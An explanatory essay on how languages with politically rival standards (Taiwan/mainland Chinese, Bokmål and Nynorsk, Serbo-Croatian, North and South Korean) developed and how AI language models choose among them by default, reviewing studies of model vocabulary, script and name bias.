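# Whose norms an AI model adopts when speakers of one language are politically divided

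## How can one language have rival norms, and where does a model have to choose?

Many languages have more than one correct written form. The difference between British "colour" and American "color" causes no political dispute, but in some languages the competing forms are used by governments or parties that are in dispute. Beijing and Taipei teach different characters for the same Chinese words and disagree about what to call Taiwan's institutions. North and South Korea each keep their own rules for Korean. Serbs, Croats, Bosniaks and Montenegrins can read one another's newspapers, yet they have four names for the language. People who follow the same spelling rules can also disagree about terms, as when American politicians argue over whether to call a levy on inheritances an "estate tax" or a "death tax".

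A language model, an AI system that writes text in reply to a user's request, cannot avoid choosing where these differences arise. A user who asks for a paragraph of Chinese gets simplified or traditional characters, one side's everyday words or the other's, and often a name for something in dispute. "Choice" here means only that the text came out one way when it could have come out another, not that the model deliberated. A model's default is what it produces when the user specifies no variety, country or viewpoint.

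### Varieties, standards and planning

A variety is any identifiable form of a language, such as Taiwanese Mandarin, European Portuguese or the English of Glasgow. A standard is a variety set down in dictionaries, grammars and spelling rules and taught in schools. A pluricentric language, such as English, German, Portuguese, Korean or Chinese, has more than one standard, usually because more than one state uses it. Linguists usually class Russian and Japanese as having a single standard.

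The American linguist Haugen (1966), in *Dialect, Language, Nation*, divided the making of a standard language into four parts. A community selects a variety to serve as the norm. Scholars codify it, aiming at one spelling for every word and one word for every meaning. Writers and officials elaborate it until it serves for science and government as well as for talk at home. Finally, people have to accept it. Language planning is a deliberate effort, usually by a state or an academy, to change a language's form, status or teaching.

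Selection is political. Haugen wrote that to choose one variety as the norm "means to favor the group of people speaking that variety", who gain prestige and a head start in the competition for power. Groups of equal standing will resist, and Haugen expected the resistance to grow with the linguistic distance between the groups. But he added that people who feel strong solidarity tolerate great differences, while even small ones are enough to alienate people who don't. This qualification matters a good deal for Chinese.

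Both governments on the Taiwan Strait have written their language planning into law. 山本 (Yamamoto) compares the two statutes in *海峡両岸・中国語の世界* ("The two sides of the strait and the world of Chinese"). China's 2000 law made Putonghua ("common speech") and Chinese characters the nation's common language and script. Taiwan's 2019 law counts Guoyu ("national language") as one of several national languages, along with Hokkien, Hakka and the indigenous languages. Putonghua and Guoyu, the two sides' standards of Mandarin, are closely related. Both take their pronunciation from the Beijing dialect and their grammar from the written vernacular of the early twentieth century.

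### Why "language or dialect" is partly a political judgement

Linguistics alone cannot settle whether two varieties are one language or two. Haugen attributed this to the two senses of "language" and "dialect". The structural sense depends on common descent and on how well speakers understand one another, which is a matter of degree. In the functional sense, a "language" is the norm that speakers of different dialects share, and it has prestige that the dialects lack. Piedmontese, from north-western Italy, has a long written tradition and is structurally a separate language from both Italian and French, but it is considered "only" a dialect because Italy took its standard from Tuscan.

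The linguist Heinz Kloss gave the two senses separate names in 1952. An *Abstand* language is a language by distance. Basque is one, because it differs so much from its neighbours that linguists would call it a language even if it had never been written. An *Ausbau* language is a language by development, which people have deliberately reshaped into "a vehicle of variegated literary expression" (Kloss, quoted in Tosco, *Introduction*). Danish, Swedish and Norwegian are examples. Their speakers understand one another fairly well, but each country built its own standard from its own dialects. When standards are based on the same dialect, or nearly the same one, Kloss counted them as one pluricentric language. Serbian, Croatian, Bosnian and Montenegrin fit this description because all four are based on the Shtokavian dialect, though their governments treat them as separate languages.

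In *Rethinking the Ausbau–Abstand dichotomy into a continuous and multivariate system*, Fishman preferred two separate scales to an either-or distinction, and argued that studies of planned changes to a language's form need only the scale of development. That is also the scale governments can act on, since a ministry can move two standards apart by publishing new dictionaries and schoolbooks while ordinary speech changes little.

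Whether Hokkien, which most people in Taiwan can speak, counts as a language or a dialect depends on who is classifying it. Hokkien and Mandarin are not mutually intelligible, so by linguistic distance they are two languages, and Taiwan's 2019 law treats them that way. An official Chinese style guide, *关于正确使用涉台宣传用语的意见* (2016) ("Opinions on the correct use of publicity terms concerning Taiwan"), classes Hokkien as a dialect of Chinese and bars the Taiwanese name for it, 台语 ("Taiwanese language"). It also requires quotation marks around 国语 (Guoyu) when the word refers to Taiwan's standard. A model that answers "What do people speak in Taiwan?" therefore adopts one side's vocabulary, even though the question does not look political.

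### Form, register and framing

A model's choices fall into three layers. Form covers script, spelling and vocabulary. Register is the variety of a language that suits a situation, which may be formal or casual, polite or familiar in address, standard or colloquial. Framing is the names, emphasis and account a text uses to present a contested matter.

One short question can involve all of them. Suppose someone asks a friend, in Chinese, whether they have seen the video of a speech by Taiwan's president. An editor in Beijing following official style would write the sentence at the top of the table. A writer in Taipei would more likely write one of the two at the bottom. Each row changes one thing.

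| Sentence | Change from the row above | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 你看了台湾地区领导人讲话的视频吗？ | (Beijing's version) | Have you seen the video of the speech by the leader of the Taiwan region? |
| 你看了台灣地區領導人講話的視頻嗎？ | Script: traditional characters for simplified | Same |
| 你看了台灣地區領導人講話的影片嗎？ | Vocabulary: 影片 (*yingpian*) for 視頻 (*shipin*), "video" | Same |
| 你看了台灣總統講話的影片嗎？ | Framing: 總統, "president", for 地區領導人, "leader of the region" | Have you seen the video of the speech by Taiwan's president? |
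| 你有看台灣總統講話的影片嗎？ | Register: colloquial 有看 for standard 看了, "have seen" | Same, but casual |

Script is the most visible difference and the easiest to convert. Nine of the sixteen characters change shape between the top two rows, but the words stay the same. Script is also a poor guide to politics, because Hong Kong and Macau use traditional characters while Singapore and Malaysia use simplified ones. Choosing a script doesn't settle how to write every character. The standard traditional form of the first character in "Taiwan" is 臺, but people in Taiwan often write 台, even in formal texts.

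Even everyday words can be politically sensitive when Taiwan and China use different ones. A tomato is *fanqie* in Taiwan and *xihongshi* in China, and Taiwan Insight's *Words of Influence* (2024) compares such pairs to "rubbish bin" and "garbage can". But Taiwanese who use mainland words online are often publicly corrected, and the people who correct them are nicknamed *zhiyu jingcha*, "China-language police", a term whose first syllable comes from a derogatory name for China. Language Log's *Taiwan Mandarin vs. Mainland Mandarin* describes some of these expressions as sensitive in ways English speakers can hardly imagine. The study *(De)Legitimizing Language Policing* found the corrections in online exchanges that had not begun as political. The correctors treat Taiwan's standard as the baseline and single out particular features as imports from China.

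The boundary is moving, however. Yip (2025), in *TikTok and Xiaohongshu Are China's New Tools in Taiwan*, reports that young Taiwanese are now likely to say *shipin* (視頻) too. This is a journalist's observation, not a count, but if it is right, a model that writes 視頻 for a reader in Taipei could match how a twenty-year-old talks and still draw objections from someone else.

The differences also depend on register. Colloquial Mandarin in Taiwan has absorbed grammar from Hokkien, such as 有看 in the last row. Taiwan's formal standard lacks most of these features and is much closer to Putonghua, though few people speak it in pure form. So the more formally a model writes, the less the two sides' Chinese will differ, and a text can be correct by the Taipei dictionary but still not sound like something a Taiwanese person would send to a friend. A writer also has to choose between the familiar 你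 and the polite 您 for "you".

Beijing leaves individual editors little choice about framing. The 2016 style guide strictly forbids "President of the Republic of China" as a title for Taiwan's leader and prescribes 台湾地区领导人, "leader of the Taiwan region", or 台湾当局领导人, "leader of the Taiwan authorities". It also rules out "Taiwan government". Writers must call Taiwan's laws "relevant regulations of the Taiwan region" and its legislators "representatives of public opinion", and they may not shorten the period of Japanese colonial rule to 日治, "Japanese rule". This vocabulary was still in use in May 2026, when China Daily's *Secessionists' 'word game' belies their anxiety* (2026) referred to the governing party's "authorities of China's Taiwan region".

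The other side objects that such titles demote a head of state. *Why is the Taiwan President called Leader or Ruler?* (2025), an advocacy page, argues that English-language journalists who write "leader" reinforce Beijing's view of Taiwan as a province, whether or not they mean to. Leaving the title out doesn't fully avoid the dispute, because the Chinese guide recommends replacing the titles of officials in Taiwan's national-level bodies with a plain "Mr" or "Ms".

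The layers of a single text can follow different norms. In the third row of the table, the characters and everyday words are Taiwanese and the politics is Beijing's. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) describes this combination as a method of disinformation, in which China converts a text to traditional characters and then has AI swap in Taiwanese vocabulary. The article also calls the grammar on the two sides identical, which is nearly true of formal prose and less true of chat. The reverse combination is just as easy to write. The sentence 你看了台湾总统讲话的视频吗？ uses Taipei's title for its president with Beijing's characters and Beijing's word for "video". A test that checked only the script of a model's output would misjudge both sentences.

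### Who is divided from whom

The Taiwan question involves two governments, each of which maintains its own standard. In such cases, software can use a user's location or language setting to choose between the standards. The setting zh-TW, for instance, denotes Chinese as written in Taiwan.

A user's location is a much weaker guide to which norms they use when the division runs between communities inside one state. Norway has two official written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. Bokmål grew out of Danish and educated city speech, while Nynorsk was built by a nineteenth-century scholar from western rural dialects. Knowing that a user lives in Norway does not reveal which standard they write.

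People who share the same spelling, grammar and dictionary can still divide by party over which word to use. In Taiwan, what to call China is a partisan issue. In a Taipei Times report from William Lai's time as premier, before he became president in 2024, Chung Li-hua described a campaign by legislators and academics to remove "mainland" from official documents. One legislator argued that using the word meant accepting the Kuomintang's (KMT) "one country, two areas" framework, in which Taiwan is part of China. Lai, of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), said only "China", while the previous premier, Lin Chuan, had said "the mainland" or "Mainland China". The political scientist Arthur Ding advised the government not to make the change yet, because he feared it would deepen Beijing's mistrust. An unnamed official said the choice depended on context, like the choice between "Washington"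 and "the US".

The argument continued in a 2025 Taipei Times opinion article, which lists "mainland China" among the "politically packaged phrases" that Taiwanese should stop accepting uncritically. Beijing also restricts the word, for different reasons. Under *关于正确使用涉台宣传用语的意见*, Chinese writers may call their own country 大陆 ("the mainland") only in contrast with Taiwan. A model writing flawless Taiwanese Mandarin must still choose between 中國 ("China"), 大陸 ("the mainland") and 對岸 ("the other side"), because the language setting doesn't determine which to use.

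Form can become partisan too. Around 2000, KMT and DPP areas of Taiwan adopted different systems for spelling Mandarin in Latin letters.

### How a model learns to write

In pretraining, the first of two main stages in building a language model, the model learns to predict large amounts of text, such as web pages and books, one piece at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable. The model can pick up Taiwanese usage without anyone labeling pages as Taiwanese. If 總統 and traditional characters have already appeared, 影片 is more likely to come next than it would be in a text from Beijing. At this level, choosing between 影片 and 視頻 means comparing their probabilities, given everything earlier in the text.

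A language model reads text in pieces called tokens. A token is often part of a word in English and often a single character in Chinese. Computers store 湾 and 灣 as different characters, so the model receives them as different tokens and has to learn from usage that they mean the same thing.

Post-training then adjusts the pretrained model to behave as an assistant. Developers give it sample answers to imitate, have people or other models rate its replies, and train it towards higher-rated replies. This stage shapes how politely the model addresses the user and how it handles a disputed name.

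Two further influences act while the model is in use. System instructions are text that a developer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. A bank in Taipei could use them to require traditional characters and Taiwanese vocabulary. They change the text the model has to continue but not its internal numbers, so they do not always work. A model's controllability is how reliably it switches to a language variety when told to. Retrieval means looking up documents when the model answers and adding them to that text. If a China Daily article is retrieved for a question about Taiwan, the model may repeat the article's phrase "China's Taiwan region", whatever it learned in training.

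## How have states and academies dealt with divided standards?

Most of the text a language model learns from follows rules that a committee approved and schools taught. Divided languages have usually had rival committees, and there have sometimes been attempts to make them agree. Norway, Yugoslavia, China and Korea each handled the problem differently.

Haugen described four steps of standardisation: selection and codification, which shape a language's form, and elaboration and acceptance, which concern its use. Where several groups of equal standing share a language, planners can look for a dialect that lies between the extremes. If there is none, they can build a new standard by reconstructing a common ancestor, going back to older writing, or taking the most widespread forms. Haugen warned that these methods can easily clash.

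Haugen called the fourth step acceptance in 1966, propagation in 1972 and implementation in 1987. By implementation he meant the efforts of writers, institutions and governments to adopt and spread the chosen form, and he thought universal schooling had made this a major question for education. "Implementation" suits divided languages better than "acceptance", because a government can implement a standard for decades without persuading the other side to accept it.

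Reviewing Haugen's model after fifty years, Joseph, Rutten and Vosters (2020) object that he pictured standards as coming down from an elite, when some arise without a plan. They cite research that attributes the convergence of German spelling in the sixteenth century more to innovations in printing than to the advice of grammarians. Joseph calls planned standardisation "engineered" and unplanned standardisation "circumstantial".

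### Norway: two standards that would not merge

When Norway left its union with Denmark in 1814, after some four centuries, its people spoke Norwegian dialects and wrote Danish. *The two Norwegian official written standards, bokmål and nynorsk* (Bull, 2019) describes how two private citizens proposed opposite remedies. Knud Knudsen, a teacher in Oslo, wanted to replace Danish forms one by one with forms used by educated townspeople in the south-east. Ivar Aasen, a self-taught man from the west, travelled the country recording rural dialects and then built a new standard from them, with a normative grammar in 1864 and a dictionary in 1873. Knudsen's approach led to Bokmål and Aasen's to Nynorsk, though these names date only from 1929.

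Norway's parliament gave the two written standards equal status in 1885, when neither was fully developed. From 1892 each municipality could decide which one its schools would use. The aim had been to replace Danish with Norwegian, and nobody had planned for two standards. By the early twentieth century many politicians and scholars regarded the result as an accident that further planning could correct. Their solution was to reform both standards, bringing them closer together until they became one, called Samnorsk ("common Norwegian").

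Parliament approved three such reforms, in 1917, 1938 and 1959. The first added optional forms from eastern dialects to Bokmål, so writers could use *hytta* or *hytten* for "the cottage" and *stein* or *sten* for "stone". The second made many of these forms compulsory. Bull reprints a folktale that Haugen collected in successive spellings. One clause from it, "Then he came home one evening in the haymaking", shows how far the convergence went.

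| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| 1899, mainly Danish | Saa kom han hjem en Kveld i Slaattaannen |
| Bokmål, 1938 rules, radical forms | Så kom han heim en kveld i slåttonna |
| Nynorsk, 1938 rules | Så kom han heim ein kveld i slått-onna |
| Private conservative standard, 1962 | Så kom han hjem en kveld i slåttonnen |

The two middle rows differ only in the word for "a" and a hyphen. The last row shows what the reformers' opponents wrote. They belonged to Riksmålsforbundet, an association that maintained its own conservative form of Dano-Norwegian. In the 1950s they led what one historian has called the strongest act of civil disobedience in Norwegian history. Members toured the country to rally opposition. Campaigners advised parents to "correct" their children's schoolbooks by hand, and upper secondary students in the town of Fredrikstad burned some schoolbooks.

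The government gave way gradually. In 1964 it appointed a committee under the linguist Hans Vogt to make "language peace", and in 1981 Parliament readmitted many of the conservative forms that earlier reforms had excluded from Bokmål. But a clause in the 1971 law that set up a national language council still required the council to support developments that would bring the two standards together in the long run. In October 2002 a parliamentary committee recommended repealing the clause and conceded that it had had little effect on spelling policy (Stortinget, *Innst. O. nr. 3 (2002-2003)*). Riksmålsforbundet's *1980- og 1990-årene*, an account by one of the parties to the dispute, dates the end of the clause's practical effect to 1981.

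The policy still changed the language. Bull notes that Bokmål and Nynorsk are now much closer to each other than when the reforms began. The official view of them also changed. Stortinget's *Innst. S. nr. 109 (2001-2002)* describes them as two traditions that once fought for national hegemony and have since become parts of a shared culture.

### Serbo-Croatian: from one agreement to four standards

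Yugoslavia tried to maintain a single language by recognising two forms of it. In December 1954 the Serbian cultural society Matica srpska gathered writers and linguists in Novi Sad, where they agreed that Serbs, Croats and Montenegrins had one language with two pronunciations. "Milk" is *mleko* in the pronunciation most of Serbia uses and *mlijeko* in the one usual in Croatia, Bosnia and Montenegro. The Latin and Cyrillic scripts would have equal status. The language's official name had to mention both Serbs and Croats, but the agreement did not mention Bosnia's Muslims.

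Matica srpska and its counterpart in Zagreb, Matica hrvatska, then published a joint spelling manual in 1960, with one edition in each script. Their cooperation ended over a joint dictionary. When its first two volumes came out in 1967, Croatian critics complained that it presented Serbian words as the norm and Croatian ones as regional variants. Matica hrvatska withdrew, and Matica srpska finished the dictionary alone.

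In March 1967 Croatia's leading scholarly and cultural institutions issued a Declaration on the Name and Status of the Croatian Literary Language. They asked for a constitutional guarantee that Slovene, Croatian, Serbian and Macedonian would be equal, and for the use of Croatian in Croatia's own schools, press and offices. Their main complaint was that, in practice, federal offices, the army and the national news agency were imposing Serbian as if it were the common language. A group of Serbian writers soon replied that, if there were two languages, Serbs in Croatia had a right to schooling in theirs and Belgrade television should use Cyrillic. The Communist Party condemned both texts. In 1971 Matica hrvatska renounced the Novi Sad agreement, and the authorities destroyed most copies of a new Croatian spelling manual.

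After Yugoslavia broke up, each new government chose its own standard. Croatia's 1990 constitution makes Croatian in Latin script official, and Serbia's 2006 constitution does the same for Serbian in Cyrillic. Bosnia recognises Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian. Montenegro made Montenegrin official in 2007 and added two letters, *ś* and *ź*, to its alphabet two years later. Because all four standards are based on the same dialect, codifiers had to find or promote differences that most speakers could ignore in conversation. Schools then made these differences matter socially, most visibly in parts of Bosnia where children in the same building follow separate curricula in Bosnian and Croatian.

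Linguists, writers and activists from all four countries objected to this separation in the Declaration on the Common Language, presented in Sarajevo in March 2017. They described their shared language as pluricentric, like German or English, and asked governments to stop segregating pupils and commissioning needless translations. Croatia's president, its prime minister and the head of its academy of sciences dismissed the initiative. The term "common language" reminds such opponents of a Yugoslav policy under which Croatian lost ground. The declaration leaves each state free to codify its own variety, so the two sides disagree more about whether a shared name would eventually bring back a shared standard than about spelling.

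### Chinese: a reform that only one side adopted

The Nationalist government, which later moved to Taiwan, published a list of 324 simplified Chinese characters in 1935 and withdrew it the next year after conservatives objected. The People's Republic took up the idea again, and in January 1956 its State Council approved 515 simplified characters and 54 simplified components. A 1964 list extended the simplified components to other characters, bringing the total to more than 2,200. The stated purpose was to increase literacy. The state controlled the schools, newspapers and publishers, so it could apply the reform almost everywhere at once.

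As late as 1954, the scholar and official Lo Chia-lun was campaigning for simplification in Taiwan too. Beijing's decision made that position very hard to defend. The Nationalists claimed to be the true guardians of Chinese culture, and keeping the old characters became part of that claim. Taiwan's education ministry fixed standard forms for 4,808 common characters in 1982. Hong Kong, under British rule until 1997, kept traditional characters without a comparable campaign. Its post-handover constitution makes Chinese an official language without specifying a script, but schools and newspapers still use traditional characters.

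Computers in China and Taiwan also stored text differently. China's GB 2312 standard, from 1980, covered simplified characters, while Taiwan's Big5, from 1984, covered traditional ones. A computer set up for one standard displayed files in the other as gibberish. Unicode, the international standard that began to replace both in the 1990s, includes both sets of characters, so the choice of script became a software setting.

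Hong Kongers have often read simplified characters as a sign of domination from Beijing. When a local broadcaster put simplified subtitles on a Mandarin news programme in 2016, the regulator received more than 10,000 complaints. For many families in Taiwan, however, the dominating standard was the Mandarin that the Nationalists imposed from Taipei. After 1945 they made it the language of schooling, teachers punished children for speaking Hokkien or Hakka, and the law restricted broadcasting in those languages until 1993.

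Nobody has made a serious official attempt to merge the traditional and simplified Chinese scripts. In 2009 Ma Ying-jeou of the KMT, then Taiwan's president, proposed that people "recognise the traditional and write the simplified". Opponents accused him of making a concession to Beijing, and his office explained that the advice was for readers in China. Editors from China and Taiwan produced a joint dictionary, published in 2012, which lists both sides' words together without changing either side's usage.

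### Korean: two standards and an unfinished dictionary

In 1933, under Japanese rule, the Korean Language Society published a unified spelling that took the speech of middle-class Seoul as its norm. Both Korean states started from these rules after 1945. The North dropped Chinese characters from ordinary print within a few years and issued its own spelling rules in 1954.

Speaking to linguists in 1966, North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, named the speech of Pyongyang as the new basis of the norm and complained that Seoul's was full of foreign words. He also rejected the term "standard language", because people might take it to mean the language of Seoul, and chose *munhwaŏ*, "cultured language", instead. Linguists issued rules for it the same year and replaced thousands of words of Chinese or foreign origin with native ones. South Korea's rules of 1988 define the standard as the modern Seoul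 speech that educated people use. Some words differ in their first letter. "Labour", for example, is 로동 (*rodong*) in Pyongyang and 노동 (*nodong*) in Seoul.

In 2005, lexicographers from North and South Korea started work on a joint dictionary, which Moon Ik-hwan, a South Korean pastor, had proposed to Kim in Pyongyang in 1989. Its title calls Korean the "people's language" to avoid both states' names for it. The teams planned about 300,000 entries and met 25 times before political tensions stopped the meetings at the end of 2015. They agreed on many questions of alphabetical order and spelling, but not on the initial *r*.

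The North has since moved in the opposite direction. A law of January 2023, the Pyongyang Cultured Language Protection Act, treats South Korean usage as a "puppet" way of speaking and allows the death penalty in serious cases of spreading it. South Korea has about twice the North's population, and its television dramas reach Northern viewers illegally, so the Northern government has reason to fear a standard that spreads among its people without official planning.

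### Does a merged standard look like the larger side's?

The smaller group is likely to see any merged standard as the larger group's standard under a neutral name. This happened in Yugoslavia, where Serbs outnumbered Croats, the capital was in Belgrade, and Croatian institutions said plainly that the common language was Serbian in practice. But some Serbs also felt that they were losing Cyrillic.

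In Norway, conservative users of Bokmål led the revolt against merging it with Nynorsk, even though Bokmål was the majority standard throughout. They objected because the reforms brought rural and working-class forms into their children's books. Some Nynorsk users also disliked the policy and founded a separate union in 1965 to oppose it. Both groups believed they were giving up more than they gained.

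These are the only two real mergers among the four cases, since the Chinese and Korean dictionaries recorded differences without abolishing them. Two cases are too few for a general law, but they suggest that relative size matters less than who has to give up forms they already write and who runs the offices that apply the new rules. In Yugoslavia, the same people could complain of both. The Croatian and Serbian standards also differed little, which supports Haugen's remark that alienated groups object to small differences.

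### Equality in law and defaults in practice

A second claim is that legal equality between standards matters less than which standard schools and tools use by default. Norway is the best test of this because its two standards have been legally equal since 1885.

At its peak in the 1940s, Nynorsk was the written standard of about a third of schoolchildren. On 1 October 2025, it was that of 68,842 out of 621,961 pupils, or 11%, according to Statistics Norway's *Pupils in primary and lower secondary school*. Nearly half the pupils in Vestland, on the west coast, have Nynorsk, while almost all in Oslo have Bokmål.

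Some of the decline comes from pupils who start school in Nynorsk and later switch to Bokmål. About 12% switch during the ten years of compulsory school, according to *Rapport om språkbyte* (2022), which Norway's centre for Nynorsk education prepared for the Language Council (Språkrådet). Roughly half of those who finish compulsory school in Nynorsk then switch before the end of upper secondary. Switching is more common where Bokmål is the dominant language of instruction. Several pupils said they made the decision almost by accident, when a teacher handed out books on the first day.

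Norwegian municipalities set each school's main written standard, but upper secondary pupils choose their own, according to Regjeringen's *Forslag om endringer i reglene om skriftlig hovedmål ved videregående skoler*. In Proba samfunnsanalyse's *Undersøkelse av nynorsk som hovedmål*, pupils who had left Nynorsk said they switched mainly because of massive exposure to Bokmål, which felt easier because "everything" they read was in it. Teachers, school leaders and parents did not seem to have influenced the switch.

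Software was part of that exposure. *Nynorsk programvare* (Grepstad, 2018) records that Norwegian law required schoolbooks in both standards but exempted office programs, so a child could have a Nynorsk textbook and a word processor with Bokmål menus. Campaigners noticed in 1999 that Microsoft had agreed to translate Windows for Iceland, a smaller market than theirs. Pupils at some upper secondary schools went on strike over the issue in September 2000, and 110 mayors and more than 400 head teachers signed an appeal to the government. Microsoft released a Nynorsk interface for Office in November 2003. The legal exemption ended in August 2006, four years later than an official working group had proposed for word processors.

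Equal software did not reverse Nynorsk's decline. The share of pupils with Nynorsk fell from 17% in 1990 to 12% in 2021, and Språkrådet names demography as an important cause. Norway's towns, which mostly use Bokmål, have grown while many Nynorsk districts have lost people. The link between switching to Bokmål and a school's language of instruction is also hard to interpret, because schools where Bokmål dominates tend to be in areas where Nynorsk is already weak. Pupils' explanations help show how the pressure feels, but they can't show how many would have kept Nynorsk in a different environment.

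The other language defaults that pupils encounter have also been slow to change. In June 2026 the public broadcaster NRK was still missing its target of 25% Nynorsk on radio and the web, according to ABC Nyheter's *NRK oppfylte ikke nynorskkravet* (2026).

The Yugoslav case also supports the claim. The Novi Sad agreement made the two pronunciations and scripts equal, but Croatian institutions objected in 1967 to what the army and federal offices wrote in practice. Hong Kong shows that a default can keep a script in use even when no law specifies it.

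But controlling schools and presses is not always enough to establish a standard. The Norwegian state put its preferred spelling in children's books, but many parents refused it, supported by a well-organised association and an established way of writing. Beijing introduced a second round of simplified characters in 1977 and formally withdrew it in 1986 after widespread confusion. Defaults seem to work best on people who have no strong reason to resist and no convenient alternative, such as a sixteen-year-old collecting schoolbooks.

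### What today's models inherit

In *Versteasch du mi?* ("Do you understand me?" in the German dialect of South Tyrol, in northern Italy), Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026) argue that language models are in several ways an outcome of earlier language policy. Drawing on the linguist Britta Schneider, they reason that a model needs huge amounts of text regular enough to make the next word predictable. Such text exists because states promoted one standard across a whole population, mainly through compulsory schooling, and because mass literacy then produced millions of people who wrote it.

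The same policies determined which kinds of writing exist in each variety. Textbooks, academic papers and technical documentation are nearly all in standard languages. A model trained on them learns to use those varieties for complicated explanations, and its answers add more text of the same kind. Speakers of South Tyrolean dialect use it in everyday life and in many private messages, but write formal texts in standard German. A model therefore strongly tends to use standard German even when it can follow the dialect.

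International language codes, short labels such as "hr" for Croatian, also determine how developers sort text and which varieties they test. South Tyrolean has no code of its own and falls under Bavarian, so it is hard to measure how well models handle it. Governments and academies can sometimes obtain a code for their variety. Montenegrin received one in December 2017, ten years after it became an official language.

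Platzgummer and colleagues are mainly concerned with varieties that have no standard. Their reasoning also applies to rival standards, except that a model can learn each of these, since Bokmål and Nynorsk, or simplified and traditional Chinese, all have dictionaries, schoolbooks and government documents. For historical reasons, though, there is more text in some standards than in others. Norway's parliament declared Nynorsk equal in 1885 but could not make people write as much of it, and a model learns from what people wrote. How large these inequalities are in actual training data is a separate, empirical question.

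This argument is about historical preconditions, and it leaves room for change. Platzgummer and colleagues note that technology companies mostly pursue commercial interests and do not aim to build a uniform nation. They consider the effect on variation within a language still open, because people often respect the official standard more than they use it, and models could reinforce whichever forms are most frequent. Post-training and system instructions can also move a model away from the majority usage in its training data.

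States have started to intervene again. Norway's Language Council says in *Språkstatus 2025* (Språkrådet, 2025) that Norwegian can keep its role in society only if technology works in Bokmål, Nynorsk and the dialects. Urke (2026) reported in *Norge betaler for språkmodeller trent på aviser* that the first free Norwegian-built models in both standards came out in August 2026. Where no one intervenes, a model's choice between standards is closer to what Joseph called circumstantial standardisation. A company can end up spreading one side's spelling without having heard of the Novi Sad agreement.

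## Which standard does a model write when the user has not said?

To measure a model's default, researchers need a question that doesn't specify a standard but whose answer differs between standards. In Chinese, they can ask for the name of a spiky yellow tropical fruit, because a pineapple is 鳳梨 (*fengli*) in Taiwan and 菠萝 (*boluo*) in mainland China. A question about the capital of France wouldn't reveal the default, because both sides write 巴黎. In tests of this kind in both Chinese and Portuguese, most models lean towards the standard with more speakers, though some recent models lean less and users can often override the default.

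### Mainland words for readers in Taiwan

Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Bias*, collected 110 things that have one name in mainland China and another in Taiwan. They gave eleven models a definition of each and asked for the term in one word, fifteen times in simplified characters and fifteen times in traditional ones. A within-language comparison like this one puts the same question in two varieties or scripts of one language. The prompts don't mention a country, but the script is a hint about where the user is from.

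The researchers sorted the answers into correct, misaligned and incorrect. A computer mouse, for example, is 鼠标 (*shubiao*) on the mainland and 滑鼠 (*huashu*) in Taiwan. If the definition is in traditional characters, 滑鼠 is correct and the mainland word is misaligned, even when the model writes it in traditional characters as 鼠標. Any other answer is incorrect, such as "papaya", which the Chinese model Qwen-1.5 gave for the traditional-character definition of a pineapple.

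All eleven models, even Breeze and Taiwan-LLM, which were built for Taiwan, gave misaligned answers more often in traditional characters than in simplified ones. On average, 37.5 of the 110 terms were misaligned under traditional prompts and only 4.4 under simplified prompts. Lyu and colleagues counted a term as misaligned if the other side's word appeared in at least three of the fifteen trials. The first figure therefore means that a user in Taiwan ran a real risk of getting a mainland word for about a third of the terms, not that a third of all answers were mainland words. Travel words were especially prone to this. For "tourism bureau", which is 觀光局 in Taiwan, models often wrote the mainland's 旅游局. The models also differed widely, with DeepSeek-R1 giving misaligned answers for 72 terms and Breeze for 16.

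Several models understood the question but had trouble choosing the right word. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 gave about the same share of incorrect answers in both scripts, so they identified the object equally well either way. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the share of correct answers rose under simplified prompts but stayed flat under traditional ones, so the newer model did not close the gap.

The scoring treats traditional characters as a sign of Taiwan. Hong Kong uses them too, and people there call a pineapple 菠蘿, the mainland word written in traditional characters. Some answers scored as misaligned would therefore suit a reader in Hong Kong. Lyu and colleagues deferred Hong Kong and Macau to later work.

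### The opposite result with names

The second half of the same study contradicts the idea that the models lean towards mainland China in general, which these results might suggest. Lyu and colleagues gave each model a list of twenty employees, ten with names common on the mainland and ten with names common in Taiwan. They asked it to pick the one whose name suggested the best qualifications. A model with no regional lean would pick mainland names half the time, though the best response would be to refuse.

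Most models answered, and most picked Taiwanese names more often, whether the request was in English, simplified characters or traditional characters. The five names GPT-4o picked most often were all Taiwanese in each case. The exceptions were ChatGLM-2, a Chinese model that favoured mainland names throughout, and Taiwan-LLM, which favoured mainland names when the request was in English or simplified characters.

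Matching the names for popularity did little to change the preference for Taiwanese names. Most models also picked men's names more often, and the Taiwanese list contained more of them, which explains part of the preference. But when the two halves of the list had the same mix of men and women, the models still favored Taiwanese names in about two-thirds of the experiments. The written characters seem to matter more. Baichuan-2, another Chinese model, picked the surname Chen more often when it was written in traditional script (陳) than in simplified script (陈).

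So a model can write the mainland's word for "tourism bureau" and still pick the Taiwanese applicant. The hiring task tests which applicant a model picks from a list, not the language it writes, but the result is a good reason not to infer a model's overall leanings from its vocabulary.

### What newer models do with Taiwan's Chinese

Lyu and colleagues ran their experiments between October 2024 and May 2025 on models released from 2022 to early 2025. Developers have since replaced most of those models.

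More recent work shows that models still sometimes get the script wrong, even though it is the easiest layer to convert. In *VisTW*, Tam, Shih and colleagues (2026) prompted models that take images as well as text in the style of Taiwanese Mandarin, and checked the replies for simplified characters. The rate of contamination ranged from 3% to 19% across leading models. They also measured how much mixing people notice, and used the result to penalize models that mixed scripts. After this adjustment, Google's Gemini-3-Pro led the best open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, by up to 22 percentage points on dialogue tasks. The contamination figures cover only characters, so they can't be used to tell whether the vocabulary gap has shrunk.

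Other tests measure how well models read each side's Chinese, which is a different skill. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Contextually Aligned Online Reviews to Measure LLMs' Performance Disparities*, paired 22,918 hotel reviews by Taiwanese guests with mainland guests' reviews of the same hotels, with similar ratings and lengths. Six models then guessed each reviewer's score from the text. Of the 38 significant differences in accuracy, 36 showed lower accuracy on the Taiwanese reviews, but the differences were small. When each review was presented as a single paragraph, GPT-4o guessed the exact score for 22.2% of the Taiwanese reviews and 25.0% of the mainland ones. Six of the eight human readers in a small trial also did better on the mainland reviews, so part of the gap may come from what the guests wrote.

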